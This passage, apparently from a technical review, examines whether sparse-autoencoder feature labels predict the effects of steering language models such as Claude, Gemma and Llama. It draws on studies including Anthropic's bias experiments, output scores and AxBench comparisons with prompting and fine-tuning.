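Turning up the "Gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%. Someone going by the label might have expected a decrease, since people who are aware of a bias are supposed to show less of it. The same change raised the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily fire in contexts about age.

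The results on the immigration questions were similarly surprising. One of the 29 features fires on the idea of immigrants taking jobs from native workers, but turning it up from −5 to 5 changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points. Turning up the anti-abortion feature changed them by 21.6 points, although that feature does not appear to fire on text about immigration.

Anthropic writes all these changes with a percent sign. For the political questions, the changes are in percentage points, because Anthropic describes the fall from 25% to almost zero as a decrease of 25%, and a relative decrease would have been close to 100%. The BBQ results are less clear because Anthropic shows the scores as lines on plots, with an axis from 0% to 40% in Durmus's appendix, and never states the unit of the changes. They are probably also in percentage points, given how Anthropic reports the political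 results. The unit makes a large difference, because a score of 20% would reach 30% if it rose by 10 points, but only 22% if it rose by 10% in relative terms.

The age result could arise because the feature makes the model commit to an answer where it would otherwise have chosen "unknown". That should raise bias scores in several categories at once, whatever the feature represents. The feature did raise the overall BBQ score noticeably. Counts of "unknown" answers at each steering strength would help test this explanation, but Anthropic does not report them.

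### The range in which the model still worked

For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU was highest at strengths between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. Results on PubMedQA were similar. Anthropic calls this range the "sweet spot" and was surprised that so many different features shared it.

Part of the explanation may be that damage depends mainly on how far steering shifts the model's activations. If so, features with similar maximum activations should start to damage the model at similar strengths. A random-direction control could test this, but Anthropic reports none.

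The nurse prompt shows what happens outside the range. At a strength of 12, the model no longer completed the sentence about the nurse, but greeted the user and began to discuss how women have historically dominated elementary teaching. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton and colleagues, lists the texts that activate this feature most, including one about nurses and one about schoolteachers, most of whom are women. The steered answer was therefore still on the feature's subject, but it no longer answered the question.

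Ronge and colleagues object that the sweet spot shows only that steering leaves the model undamaged. A feature that did nothing would pass the same test, and some features may score well because they have little influence. Anthropic's other results partly counter this, since some features moved political answers by around 50 points at strengths that left MMLU accuracy mostly intact. But the objection applies to features such as the immigration one, which passed the test and barely changed the answers it was supposed to change.

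Anthropic lists several other limits. It studied 29 features out of millions, and multiple-choice questions capture only a narrow part of how a model behaves. It also steered on every token, including the user's question, so steering may have changed how the model processed the question as well as how it answered. It did not compare its method with steering vectors built from labelled examples.

### Prompts had side effects too

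Prompting, like steering, can change what a model says about abortion, and Anthropic ran a small comparison of the two. Durmus gives the results for five prompts on each topic, ranging from strong support to strong opposition. Each prompt described a position and told the model to answer accordingly, and the model then answered both sets of political questions.

| Prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
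|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.05% | 40.85% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Mixed feelings on abortion | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.45% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.05% | 48.45% |
| Strongly for immigration | 38.7% | 6.4% |
| Generally for immigration | 29.6% | 4.3% |
| Balanced view of immigration | 50.65% | 24.2% |
| Cautious about immigration | 51.85% | 51.9% |
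| Strongly against immigration | 51.0% | 55.2% |

Prompts about abortion moved the share of anti-abortion answers between 12.8% and 83%, a range of about 70 points, and the share of anti-immigration answers by about 35 points, half as much. Steering with the anti-abortion feature changed these shares by 50 and 21.6 points, so its side effect was about 43% as large as its main effect. Prompting was no more precise than steering here. Unexpectedly, the prompt strongly against abortion produced fewer anti-abortion answers than the milder one, and the prompt strongly for abortion rights produced far more anti-immigration answers than its milder version.

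The model evidently connects the two issues, perhaps because people who hold one view often hold the other in the text it learned from. A prompt about one issue can therefore change answers on the other, even though its wording is a good guide to what it asks for. Some of the off-target effects of steering may also come from such connections in the model and not from mistaken labels. But these connections do not explain why the immigration feature had almost no effect on anti-immigration answers. Prompts about immigration moved those answers by about 51 points, so they were easy to change.

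### Coffee, coffins and pigeons

Ronge and colleagues wanted to know whether Anthropic's published examples were typical. They could not examine Claude, so they used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the feature labels from texts that activated each feature. They checked where selected features fired on short passages, then steered with those features and compared the output with the unsteered model's. They measured steering strength in multiples of the feature's decoder vector, so their 5 is not comparable with Anthropic's 5.

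They began by reproducing the basic result. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly the closer a sentence was to the subject. The unsteered model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, and with the feature at a strength of 2 it answered coffee. At −2, the model stopped naming coffee as the Brazilian crop in a Swedish breakfast and wrote "100% natural" instead. Steering also worked with more abstract features. With a feature for regret and sadness at a strength of 10, the model completed "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with "the day I lost my sight".

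Other features failed in ways that Ronge and colleagues group together, but that have different implications. Some labels were wrong about the input to begin with:

- A feature in layer 29 with the label "references to coffee" fires on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Turning it down to −20 made the model write "casket" in a sentence about a funeral.
- A feature labelled as being about Morocco also fires on words such as "morsel" and "morals". At 10 it changed the model's example of a North African country from Algeria to Morocco, and at 15 it filled an account of someone's day with the word "morning".
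- A feature for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" fires on photographic exposure too, and turning it down to −10 removed the word from an answer about camera settings.

In all three cases, steering had the effect that the feature's activations would suggest. Someone who had looked at more text, or at the right text, could have written a better label and predicted the result. These cases are good reasons to distrust automatic labels, but they do not show a mismatch between when a feature fires and what it does.

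Other examples come closer to showing a difference between when a feature fires and what it does. Ronge and colleagues steered with a feature about pigeons "and airborne topics", which fires on "Racing Pigeon", and asked the model for an example of a bird. Its answer changed from hummingbird to American robin, and stayed the same at strengths of 2, 5 and 10. Turning up the only tennis feature in layer 16 changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. Steering with a feature about coffee and health produced coffee at a strength of 5, tea at 6 and broken sentences at 8.

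The soccer answer is weak evidence, because even slight steering can change which word the model samples. At a strength of 1, the coffee features also changed the model's story about its favourite cocktail without introducing any coffee. The pigeon result is stronger evidence because it held over a fivefold range of strengths, but it comes from one prompt, and Ronge and colleagues ran no random-direction control to check whether steering in other directions also produces robins.

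They also compared features whose labels are identical. Three features, in layers 6, 19 and 29, all have the label "references to coffee", and the layer 29 feature is the one that fires on "coff". The continuations of "My favorite drink is" were as follows:

| Strength | Layer 6 | Layer 19 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | margarita, with a mention of coffee drinks | margarita | margarita |
| 5 | mostly the word "coffee", repeated | coffee, in fluent text | margarita |
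| 10 | jumbled coffee words | coffee, in fluent text | coffee, in fluent text |
| 20 | jumbled coffee words | a cup "of black" with cream | coffee, in fluent text |
| 30 | jumbled fragments | lists of shops, grounds and beans | coffee, in fluent text |

All three labels had the right subject, including the one that was wrong about the input. None indicated the steering strength needed, and no single strength produced a fluent answer about coffee with all three features. Residual vectors often grow longer in later layers, so a strength of 5 may be a much smaller relative change in layer 29 than in layer 6, which would explain some of the difference.

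Labels were also poor at separating features within a layer. Layer 18 has five coffee features with slightly different labels, and Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten terms to suit each one. The intended feature was the most active on only two of the five lists. Steering with the feature for coffee "and its cultural significance" produced mentions of coffee at a strength of 5, but at 20 and above the output drifted into the vocabulary of tea estates and leaf grades. A neighbouring feature, for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee", fires after phrases such as "cup of", even in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. Steering with it produced a glass of water at 5 and a glass of wine at 10.

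Some labels could not have predicted anything. One feature labelled as being about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

Ronge and colleagues state that their examples are not representative, so they give no failure rate. They argue that a few easily found failures are enough to cause concern if anyone wants to rely on steering for safety. That is a reasonable standard for a safety mechanism, but it doesn't show how often a typical label is right. They also assume that a small open model with a fairly small dictionary behaves like Claude. They propose treating features as regulators treat drugs, by testing what an intervention does across many cases without first requiring a full account of how it works.

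### Wrong sign and wrong subject

Defenders of labels can reply that this view mixes two kinds of failure. A label may name the right subject but not say in which direction steering will push the model on it. The rise in the gender bias score is an example of this kind of failure, a wrong sign. Steering may also change something the label doesn't mention, such as the age bias score, which went up. This is a wrong subject.

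Anthropic similarly says that its labels capture the topics of the texts that activate a feature. A text about discrimination may condemn it, describe it or practise it, so a label based on a mixture of such texts can be accurate without indicating whether steering will make the model more or less prejudiced.

A closer reading of the texts that activate the gender feature would have helped predict its effects. The strongest examples that Templeton and colleagues show include statements that female nurses outnumber male nurses by about ten to one and that teaching children has traditionally been women's work. The examples are mostly claims about which jobs women do. Someone who read them might well have expected the steered model to call the nurse "she", as it had already done in May, and to favour stereotyped answers in general. The word "awareness" in the label suggested a critical attitude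 that the texts only partly support, so the surprise came as much from shortening the texts to a label as from the feature.

Wrong signs are also easy to discover, because the experimenter already knows what to measure. Turning the feature up and then down on a few relevant questions should show which way it pushes. A wrong subject is harder to discover, because the effect could be on any subject. Anthropic found the effect on age only because it ran every feature through every test, and its tests covered a tiny share of what Claude can do.

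The reply therefore explains some of the results but not the most troublesome ones. The anti-abortion feature did not appear to fire on text about immigration, so even a careful reader of its activating texts would have had no reason to mention immigration in the label. Steering one concept can also affect whatever the later layers associate with it, and a reader cannot tell from the activating texts how far the effect will spread.

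Other failures fit neither description. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with features labelled as AI self-disclaimers, Qwen switched to a contemplative voice and Gemma to a collective "we". They concluded that such a label names an "activation regime" and not a causal axis.

### Larger samples

The evidence so far comes from a few dozen features that researchers chose by hand. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead compared whole SAEs, training 90 across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by how well model-written descriptions predicted which new texts would activate a feature, and scored steering on 100 features per SAE with the method from *AxBench*.

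SAEs whose labels better predicted when their features fire also tended to steer better, but the relationship was modest. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 to 1) was about 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means that in a random pair of SAEs, the one with the better labels also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token, where tau was 0.54. In SAEs with about 520 active features per token, tau was −0.22, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

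Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the model's next-token probabilities when amplified. Among these features, the correlation between how well an SAE's descriptions fit its inputs and how well its features steer nearly disappeared. But these results are averages over SAEs, so they do not settle whether a feature with a better label steers more predictably than others in the same SAE.

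In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) asked whether a feature has the same effect each time, since a varying effect could explain why a label might fail even when it describes the feature correctly. Using three SAEs for the middle of Gemma-2-2B, they removed a feature wherever it was active, in up to 64 contexts, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Removal always subtracts the same direction from the residual stream, but later layers can turn that change into many different ones.

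Most of the features came from a task about which country a city is in, where one might expect stable effects. Of 10,632 features with enough data, only 25 pushed the token scores in one consistent direction. Another 14 had effects along a single line but with opposite signs in different contexts. About 19% had effects that varied within a small number of directions, and about 80% showed no simple pattern. Most features therefore had no single direction of effect, and few simply changed sign with context.

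Features involved in copying and rule-following were even less uniform, but they mattered. In one task, the model had to find certain words in a prompt and give the answer paired with them. Removing nine features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing similar sets of other features left it at 93.6% on average. Hoang and colleagues suggest that such a feature supports an operation rather than a particular output. A copying feature would promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so the label "copying" could be correct and still not help anyone predict which words steering will produce.

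This standard for consistency is strict. Two steered answers can both be about coffee while the scores of thousands of other tokens differ, and most people who read a label care only whether the answer is about coffee. Hoang and colleagues also removed features at their natural strength, whereas most steering pushes features far above it. A large enough push may override the context that makes the effects vary.

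## The view that a feature's outputs must be measured first

Other researchers conclude from the same failures that nobody should expect a feature to steer until they have tested what it does to the output. Some features steer much as their labels suggest and others don't at any strength. The test takes little compute and separates the two groups better than the label can. They still consider labels a reasonable way to find candidates.

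### Scoring a feature at both ends

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature an input score and an output score. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction raises most when it is passed straight through the model's final step, a shortcut called the logit lens.

The input score measures whether the feature fires on those same tokens. Arad and colleagues take 20 to 100 texts that strongly activate the feature and find the token in each text on which it fires hardest. The score is the fraction of these tokens that are on the list. A feature that fires on "primary" and promotes "primary" scores close to 1.

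The output score requires steering, but only for a single token:

1. Give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".
2. Raise the feature's activation by 10 times the activation of the most active feature on that prompt.
3. Among the tokens on the list, find the one that the steered model ranks highest as its next token. Call its rank r, its probability p and the number of tokens in the vocabulary V.
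4. Compute (1 − r/V) × p, and subtract the same quantity for the unsteered model.

The unsteered value is close to zero on a neutral prompt, so one pass through the model is enough in practice. The rank also has little effect, because Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and even a token ranked 1,000th keeps 99.6% of its probability. An output score of 0.8 means, in effect, that the steered model gives one of the feature's own tokens an 80% chance of coming next.

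Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in all. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between tended to score low on both.

Few features had both high input scores and high output scores, and those few had odd steering effects. The top token for one feature in layer 18 is "contact", but the steered model kept writing "lenses". Another feature's top token is "mission", and the steered model kept writing "statement". Each repeated word is lower on its feature's token list and often follows the top token in ordinary text. The model continued as though the top token had just appeared. Arad and colleagues suggest that such features may be worse for steering than their output scores indicate.

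The low scores in the middle layers may be misleading, since the Golden Gate Bridge feature also came from a middle layer. The logit lens skips the later layers, so its token list may poorly describe a feature that acts mainly through them. Such a feature can get a low output score because the list is wrong, even if the feature strongly affects the text.

### One feature for "primary" and one for "hair"

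The label for feature 9508 in layer 8 describes its inputs well but not its outputs. Its five top tokens are all spellings of "primary", and its input score is 0.82, so it fires mostly on that word, but its output score is only 0.000005.

Arad and colleagues used the feature to steer a model's continuation of "She saw a". At low strength, the model generated text about a woman dressed in black, as it might have without steering. At medium strength, the text was about a teacher who taught the woman's son, which they count as no effect. At high strength, the model repeated "school", with an occasional "education" and "primary".

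The last result makes sense if the later layers treat this direction as information that the previous word was "primary", since "school" often follows that word. The feature for "the" in mathematical prose behaved the same way. So feature 9508 has a function, and someone who had labelled it "the last word was 'primary'" could have predicted the outcome. Its output score is low because the score measures whether steering produces the feature's own tokens, and "school" is not one of them. Some predictable effects therefore score low.

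Feature 8827 in layer 22 shows the opposite pattern, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its top tokens are all forms of "hair", but none of them is among the tokens that activate it most strongly, so a label based only on the activating tokens might not mention hair. At a suitable steering strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl in a crowd with "her hair a mess". At a high strength, it only repeated "hair".

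### What dropping low-scoring features gains

To test whether the output score predicts steering, Arad and colleagues steered the models with each feature as the models continued 50 neutral openings for up to 20 tokens. They measured success as the average number of times tokens from the feature's list appeared in a continuation. For each feature they tried 12 strengths and kept the one that best balanced success against perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a language model.

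With every feature included, average success was 0.5 to 0.6. Dropping features with output scores below 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by about 0.4. Keeping only those above 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Some of the gain comes from discarding early layers, because features in the later layers averaged about 0.8 with no filter. Filtering by output score still helped within those layers.

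They then turned to *AxBench*, on which SAEs had done badly. The scores below are for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, on a scale from 0 to 2. LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning on labelled examples.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, no filter, run by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
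| SAE features, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, reported by Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement by comparing their filtered scores with the scores Wu and colleagues published. Their filtered scores were 1.9 times their own unfiltered scores at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31. They suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher than Wu and colleagues' because they drew different instructions or because the judge model was unstable.

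The order of averaging may also have contributed. Wu and colleagues combine the three ratings for each answer and then average over answers, while Arad and colleagues average each rating over answers and then combine the three averages. Suppose one steered answer is fluent and relevant but never mentions the concept, and another is relevant and mentions the concept but is gibberish. Each gets two ratings of 2 and one of 0. Wu and colleagues' method gives both answers 0, so the average is 0. Arad and colleagues' method gives averages of 1 for fluency, 1 for the concept and 2 for relevance, which combine to 1.2.

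The comparison with LoRA is also uneven because the filtered SAE average covers only the concepts whose features passed, while the LoRA average covers all of them. *AxBench* assigns each concept one feature per layer, so dropping a feature also drops its concept.

Other groups have since tried the output score. Wang and colleagues found that it raised the average steering score for their Gemma-2-2B SAEs from 0.133 to 0.233, but Jørgensen and Hansen saw only a "rather modest" gain in their own pipeline.

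### Labels written from outputs

If steering depends on a feature's outputs, the feature's label could be written from those outputs. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two ways to do this. The first method uses the logit lens to find the 50 tokens that a feature's direction raises most and the 50 it lowers most, and has GPT-4o mini describe what they have in common. The second clamps the feature while the model processes 32 random snippets of text, finds the tokens whose scores change most on average, and gives those to GPT-4o mini. Neither method requires searching a large body of text for passages that activate the feature.

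In one example, a feature fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it promotes the idea of war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature is about trade wars and bidding wars. Someone who labeled it based only on when it fires would expect steering to produce business news.

To compare the labels, Gur-Arieh and colleagues steered a model with each feature on three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four strengths. They did the same with two other features chosen at random, and adjusted the strengths so that each feature changed the next-token probabilities by the same amount. They then showed a judge model the original feature's label and the three sets of text, and asked which set matched the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

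For features in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, the judge was right 49.2% of the time with activation-based labels, 56.5% with logit-lens labels and 54.9% with labels from the clamping experiment, each with a margin of about 2 points. If the judge guessed whenever it didn't recognise the right set, it recognised about 24% of features from their activation-based labels and 35% from their logit-lens labels. The output-based labels were clearly better, but by this estimate they still failed for most features, even though the alternatives were random features that would rarely share a subject with the right one.

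The ranking reversed when Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well the labels described a feature's inputs, and activation-based labels did best of the single methods. In this test, another model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. Labels based on both kinds of evidence beat the best single method on both tests, by 6 to 10 points for Gemma 2.

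They also read the two kinds of label side by side for 100 features, choosing only features whose labels had passed both tests:

- For 41%, the labels said much the same thing.
- For 23%, the output-based label was a more general version of the other.
- For 23%, the labels described different aspects of the feature that made sense together.
- For 13%, the labels had no clear connection.

So the two labels differed in some way for most of these features, although both were good by the study's own standards.

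Output-based labels can only describe effects that show up as particular tokens, so they leave out features that track, for example, a word's position in a text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also did not distinguish between concepts that a feature promotes and concepts that it suppresses. An output-based label can therefore identify the right subject without indicating the direction of the effect, as happened with Anthropic's label "Gender bias awareness".

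### Discovery scores against steering effects

Researchers who want to find the features behind a behaviour often ignore feature labels and rank features by how closely their activity tracks the behaviour. For example, they might correlate each feature's activation with the probability that the model gives to the right answer. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen proved in October 2026 that such discovery scores do not in general determine what steering will do. The scores come from observing the model on ordinary prompts, which vary the residual stream in only some directions, and steering can push it in others.

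The proof constructs a second model that matches the first on every observed prompt but responds differently to steering. Suppose there are two prompts, with residual vectors x₁ and x₂, and let F(x) be the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer. Pick a direction v perpendicular to x₁ − x₂ and define:

G(x) = F(x) + t v · (x − x₁)

The extra term is zero at x₁, and also at x₂ because v is perpendicular to x₂ − x₁. Every correlation between activations and answers is therefore the same for F and G, and so is any label based on what the features fire on. But moving one unit along v changes G by t more than it changes F, and t can be any number, so the two prompts are consistent with a steering effect of any size and either sign.

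More prompts help only if the differences between them cover the steering direction. In the study's data they almost never did, and typically more than 99.9% of the steering push lay outside the directions the prompts covered. This is partly because Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, and no group had more than 11 prompts. The differences among 11 prompts can cover at most 10 of the hundreds or thousands of directions.

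They also derived the exact difference between a linear fit's prediction and the effect of a small push. For steering, this error has two sources. One is curvature, which can make the slope of the output across prompts differ from its slope at any one prompt. The other is correlation between features. Suppose two features always have the same activation and only the second affects the answer. A linear fit on the first feature will show a perfect relationship, but pushing that feature alone won't change the answer.

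Research on probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, had already run into this problem. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the information a probe had found and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They found that how well a probe could read a piece of information did not necessarily indicate how much the model relied on it.

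Guo and colleagues then measured the gap in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each. They used 11 tasks, including naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers, and split about 8,800 prompts into a large set for choosing features and a smaller one for testing them. For each task they chose the 10 features with the largest coefficients, which are the slopes of a linear fit between the feature's direction and the log-probability of the right answer. They steered with each feature slightly in both directions on the test prompts.

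| Model | Coefficient divided by measured effect | The same ratio if only noise separated them | Pairs with opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 130 | about 30 | 50% |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 270 | about 60 | 43% |
| Gemma-2-9B | about 400 | about 100 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 300 | about 60 | 40% |

The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the measured steering effects, and they had the opposite sign in 21% to 50% of the feature-task pairs. However, the groups of prompts were small and the coefficients were noisy. Guo and colleagues therefore simulated the results they would have seen if each true coefficient had equalled the true effect, and the third column shows these results. The real gaps were about four times as large as those from noise alone, which is a more cautious estimate of the mismatch than the factor of 400.

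The signs are weaker evidence. Noise alone would have given the coefficient and the estimated effect opposite signs in nearly half of the pairs, at least as many as were observed. The 80 pairs in which both were reliably different from zero are a better guide, and 22 of them had opposite signs.

Guo and colleagues recommend the gradient, the rate at which the output would change for a tiny change in each number of the residual stream. It correctly predicted the sign of the steering effect in all 380 pairs, and its predictions of the size were almost exact. This accuracy is expected because the pushes typically changed the probability of the right answer by less than 0.1%, and a gradient is bound to be accurate over short distances. When the push was equal to a feature's maximum activation, the gradient still had the right sign for at least 93% of pairs. At five times the maximum, the error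 was often more than half the size of the prediction. Templeton and colleagues did much of their steering of Claude at 5 to 10 times the maximum, so the gradient may be least reliable at the strengths people use to get visible results.

The choice of score also affects which features a researcher would pick. The gradient ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first in 16 of 28 comparisons among candidate features. The statistical test that had produced the candidates did so in three, and the coefficient in one.

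### Whether selection is still prediction

Critics can object that choosing features by a steering test gives up on predicting their effects. Someone who steers with every feature, keeps the ones that work and reports that they work has only selected the successes. Filtering would improve the scores even if nobody understood what the features represented.

Arad and colleagues have a partial answer, because their test is much narrower than the outcome it predicts. They test only the next token after one prompt, at one fixed strength. They measure the outcome on continuations of up to 20 tokens from 50 openings, or on responses of up to 128 tokens to instructions, at a strength chosen separately. Their prediction that features passing the one-token test will steer longer text better could therefore have been wrong.

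In their first experiment, though, the test and the outcome are closely related. Success means producing tokens from the same list that the output score uses, and "In my experience," is one of the 50 openings. The result mainly shows that features promoting their tokens immediately also promote them over the next 20 tokens. *AxBench* is a fairer test because a judge rates the answers against a written description of the concept, and the gains there were smaller.

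The objection applies more strongly to a rival test from Wang and colleagues. They amplify a feature for one step and measure how much more or less confident the model becomes in its most likely next tokens, whatever those tokens are. Choosing features this way gave Gemma-2-2B a steering score of 0.328, compared with 0.233 when choosing by output score. But they sorted features into tiers by this measure, steered with each tier, and kept the best tier for each SAE, so some of the gain may come from choosing the tier after seeing the steering results. Still, a test that ignores the content of the change seems to do as well as one that checks for particular words, which suggests that many features fail to steer because they have little influence of any kind.

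Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing features on one set of prompts and testing them on another. In every task and model they tried, switching off sets of up to 10 features had a larger effect on the new prompts when the features were chosen by gradient than when they were chosen by correlation or by coefficient. This shows that selecting by effect carries over to new prompts, but not that the effect matches a label, because the study measured the probability of an answer and used no labels.

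Selection also can't help a researcher steer towards a particular concept if no feature for that concept passes the test. If the only feature labelled "coffee" fails, the researcher learns not to use it, which is useful, but still has no way to steer towards coffee. In the first experiment, even the mildest useful threshold ruled out 60% of features.

Computing time also limits the approach. Arad and colleagues needed about 6 seconds per feature on one graphics processor. At that rate, a dictionary of 16,000 features takes a little over a day, and the 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would take more than six years, even if Claude ran as fast as Gemma. Gradients need far less computation, because one backward pass through the model gives an estimate for every feature at once on a given prompt.

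Researchers can use activations to shortlist features and outputs to narrow the list. *Look Before You Steer* keeps the 300 features that fire most distinctively on a task, then discards any that barely change the next-token probabilities when clamped. Only then does it try to forecast steering strengths from the geometry of the decoder directions. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* aims to forecast side effects without any steering test.

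## How often the labelled concept appears in steered text

The three views imply different success rates. If labels predict effects, steering with a random feature should usually bring the labelled concept into the text. If labels describe only when features fire, steering should often fail to do so. If researchers have to test a feature's outputs first, steering should work for the features that pass and rarely for the others. Deciding between these views requires studies that steer with many features and score all the answers in the same way.

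### Scoring a steered answer

Most of these studies use *AxBench* or a version of it. Wu and colleagues tested layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each layer. Both models were instruction-tuned, meaning they had extra training in following requests. The concepts are labels of Gemma Scope features from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE features, so each concept has a feature that is supposed to represent it. GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini wrote most of the labels. Some are concrete, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment". Others are so broad that success is hard to define, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities".

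For each concept, the steered model answers 10 everyday instructions at 14 strengths, writing up to 128 tokens each time. GPT-4o mini is the judge, and the score is the harmonic mean of its ratings for the concept (C), relevance (I) and fluency (F):

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

In one example, a model was asked to explain natural selection while being steered with a feature labelled "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". It wrote that natural selection "was a resounding success!" and praised the enthusiasm of everyone who took part. The judge gave it 1 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, so its overall score, the harmonic mean of the three, was 1.2. A model that was instead told to sound positive compared evolution to an artist patiently carving a sculpture. It got 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5.

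Wu and colleagues report average scores rather than the share of answers that succeeded, but the scoring formula limits what that share could be. An answer that scores above zero gets at least 1, for three ratings of 1, and at most 2. An average of 0.165 therefore means that between about 8% (if they all scored 2) and 16.5% (if they all scored 1) of the answers scored above zero.

The table gives the averages over the four settings, with these limits calculated for each method. The last column shows how often each method beat the SAE feature for the same concept, counting a tie as half a win.

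| Method | Average score | Share of answers above zero | Win rate against the SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 45% to 89% | 94.5% |
| Full fine-tuning (Gemma-2-2B only, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | 34% to 68% | 88.8% |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 31% to 62% | 82.5% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 12% to 24% | 58.7% |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 8% to 17% | – |

At best, about one answer in six mentioned the labelled concept, had something to do with the instruction and was readable. The concepts were sampled from the SAEs' own labels, so this is close to a success rate for ordinary labelled features. It is far lower than the published examples from Claude suggest.

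A steered answer can contain the concept and still score 0 in *AxBench*, so the scores don't quite show how often the concept appeared. Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same scoring, steered Gemma with a feature for China and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama. The model wrote a guide to Beijing, with the Forbidden City and the Great Wall. The judge gave the concept a 2, but the answer had nothing to do with Alabama, so its overall score was 0. Some of the zeros in *AxBench* are probably answers like this, in which the label predicted the subject correctly but the steering ruined the answer.

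Difference-in-means mostly failed for Templeton and colleagues when they had one or two examples per concept. Wu and colleagues used 72 texts with each concept and 72 without, which cost less than a cent per concept to generate. The method then did somewhat better than the SAE features, though still much worse than fine-tuning. This supports the suspicion that the earlier comparison favoured SAEs partly because difference-in-means had too few examples.

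### What prompting shows

For the prompting baseline, a language model reads the label and writes an instruction telling Gemma to work the concept into its answers, even where it seems out of place. Steering uses the same label to choose a direction but doesn't pass its words to Gemma.

Prompting scored about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while the SAE features scored between 0.14 and 0.19 in every setting. The labels were therefore clear enough to act on, and Gemma can evidently write about most of these concepts when prompted. The larger model scored higher with prompting but not noticeably higher with its SAE features.

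Jørgensen and Hansen think the comparison can seem unfair, because the model was trained to follow instructions. Results from Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) support them. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, they tested three activation steering methods that don't use SAEs and found them far less effective on instruction-tuned models than on the same models before instruction tuning. *AxBench* uses only instruction-tuned models, so it may show steering at its weakest and prompting at its strongest. Macocco and colleagues also found that prompting and fine-tuning were less effective at removing a concept (toxic language) than at adding one.

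The objection matters more for judging steering as a technique than for judging labels, because SAE features would have scored just as low if nobody had tried prompting. Newer steering methods haven't overturned the result. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including SAE features, on the same two Gemma models. No activation steering method brought in the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage elsewhere.

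### Three causes of a miss

Steered text can lack the labelled concept for three reasons. The label may be wrong about what activates the feature, which better labelling would fix. The steering strength may be too low or too high, which trying more strengths would fix. Or the label may correctly describe the text that activates the feature, but steering with that feature doesn't produce the concept at any strength. Only the third case shows that an accurate label can still mislead people about steering.

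*AxBench* handles steering strength reasonably well because it searches for the best strength for each concept. But the search is noisy because it uses only five instructions per concept, and when most answers score zero, five answers give little basis for choosing between strengths. Some features probably failed to produce the labelled concept because the search picked a poor strength.

The benchmark can also reveal wrong labels, because it separately tests how well each method detects its concept in text. The score is the probability that a method gives a higher value to a random text containing the concept than to one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The features that Neuronpedia had labelled with the concepts averaged 0.695. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and searched each SAE for the feature that best separated their example texts, the average was 0.917, nearly as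 good as difference-in-means at 0.942. Evidently many of the labels were on the wrong feature, or at least not on the best one.

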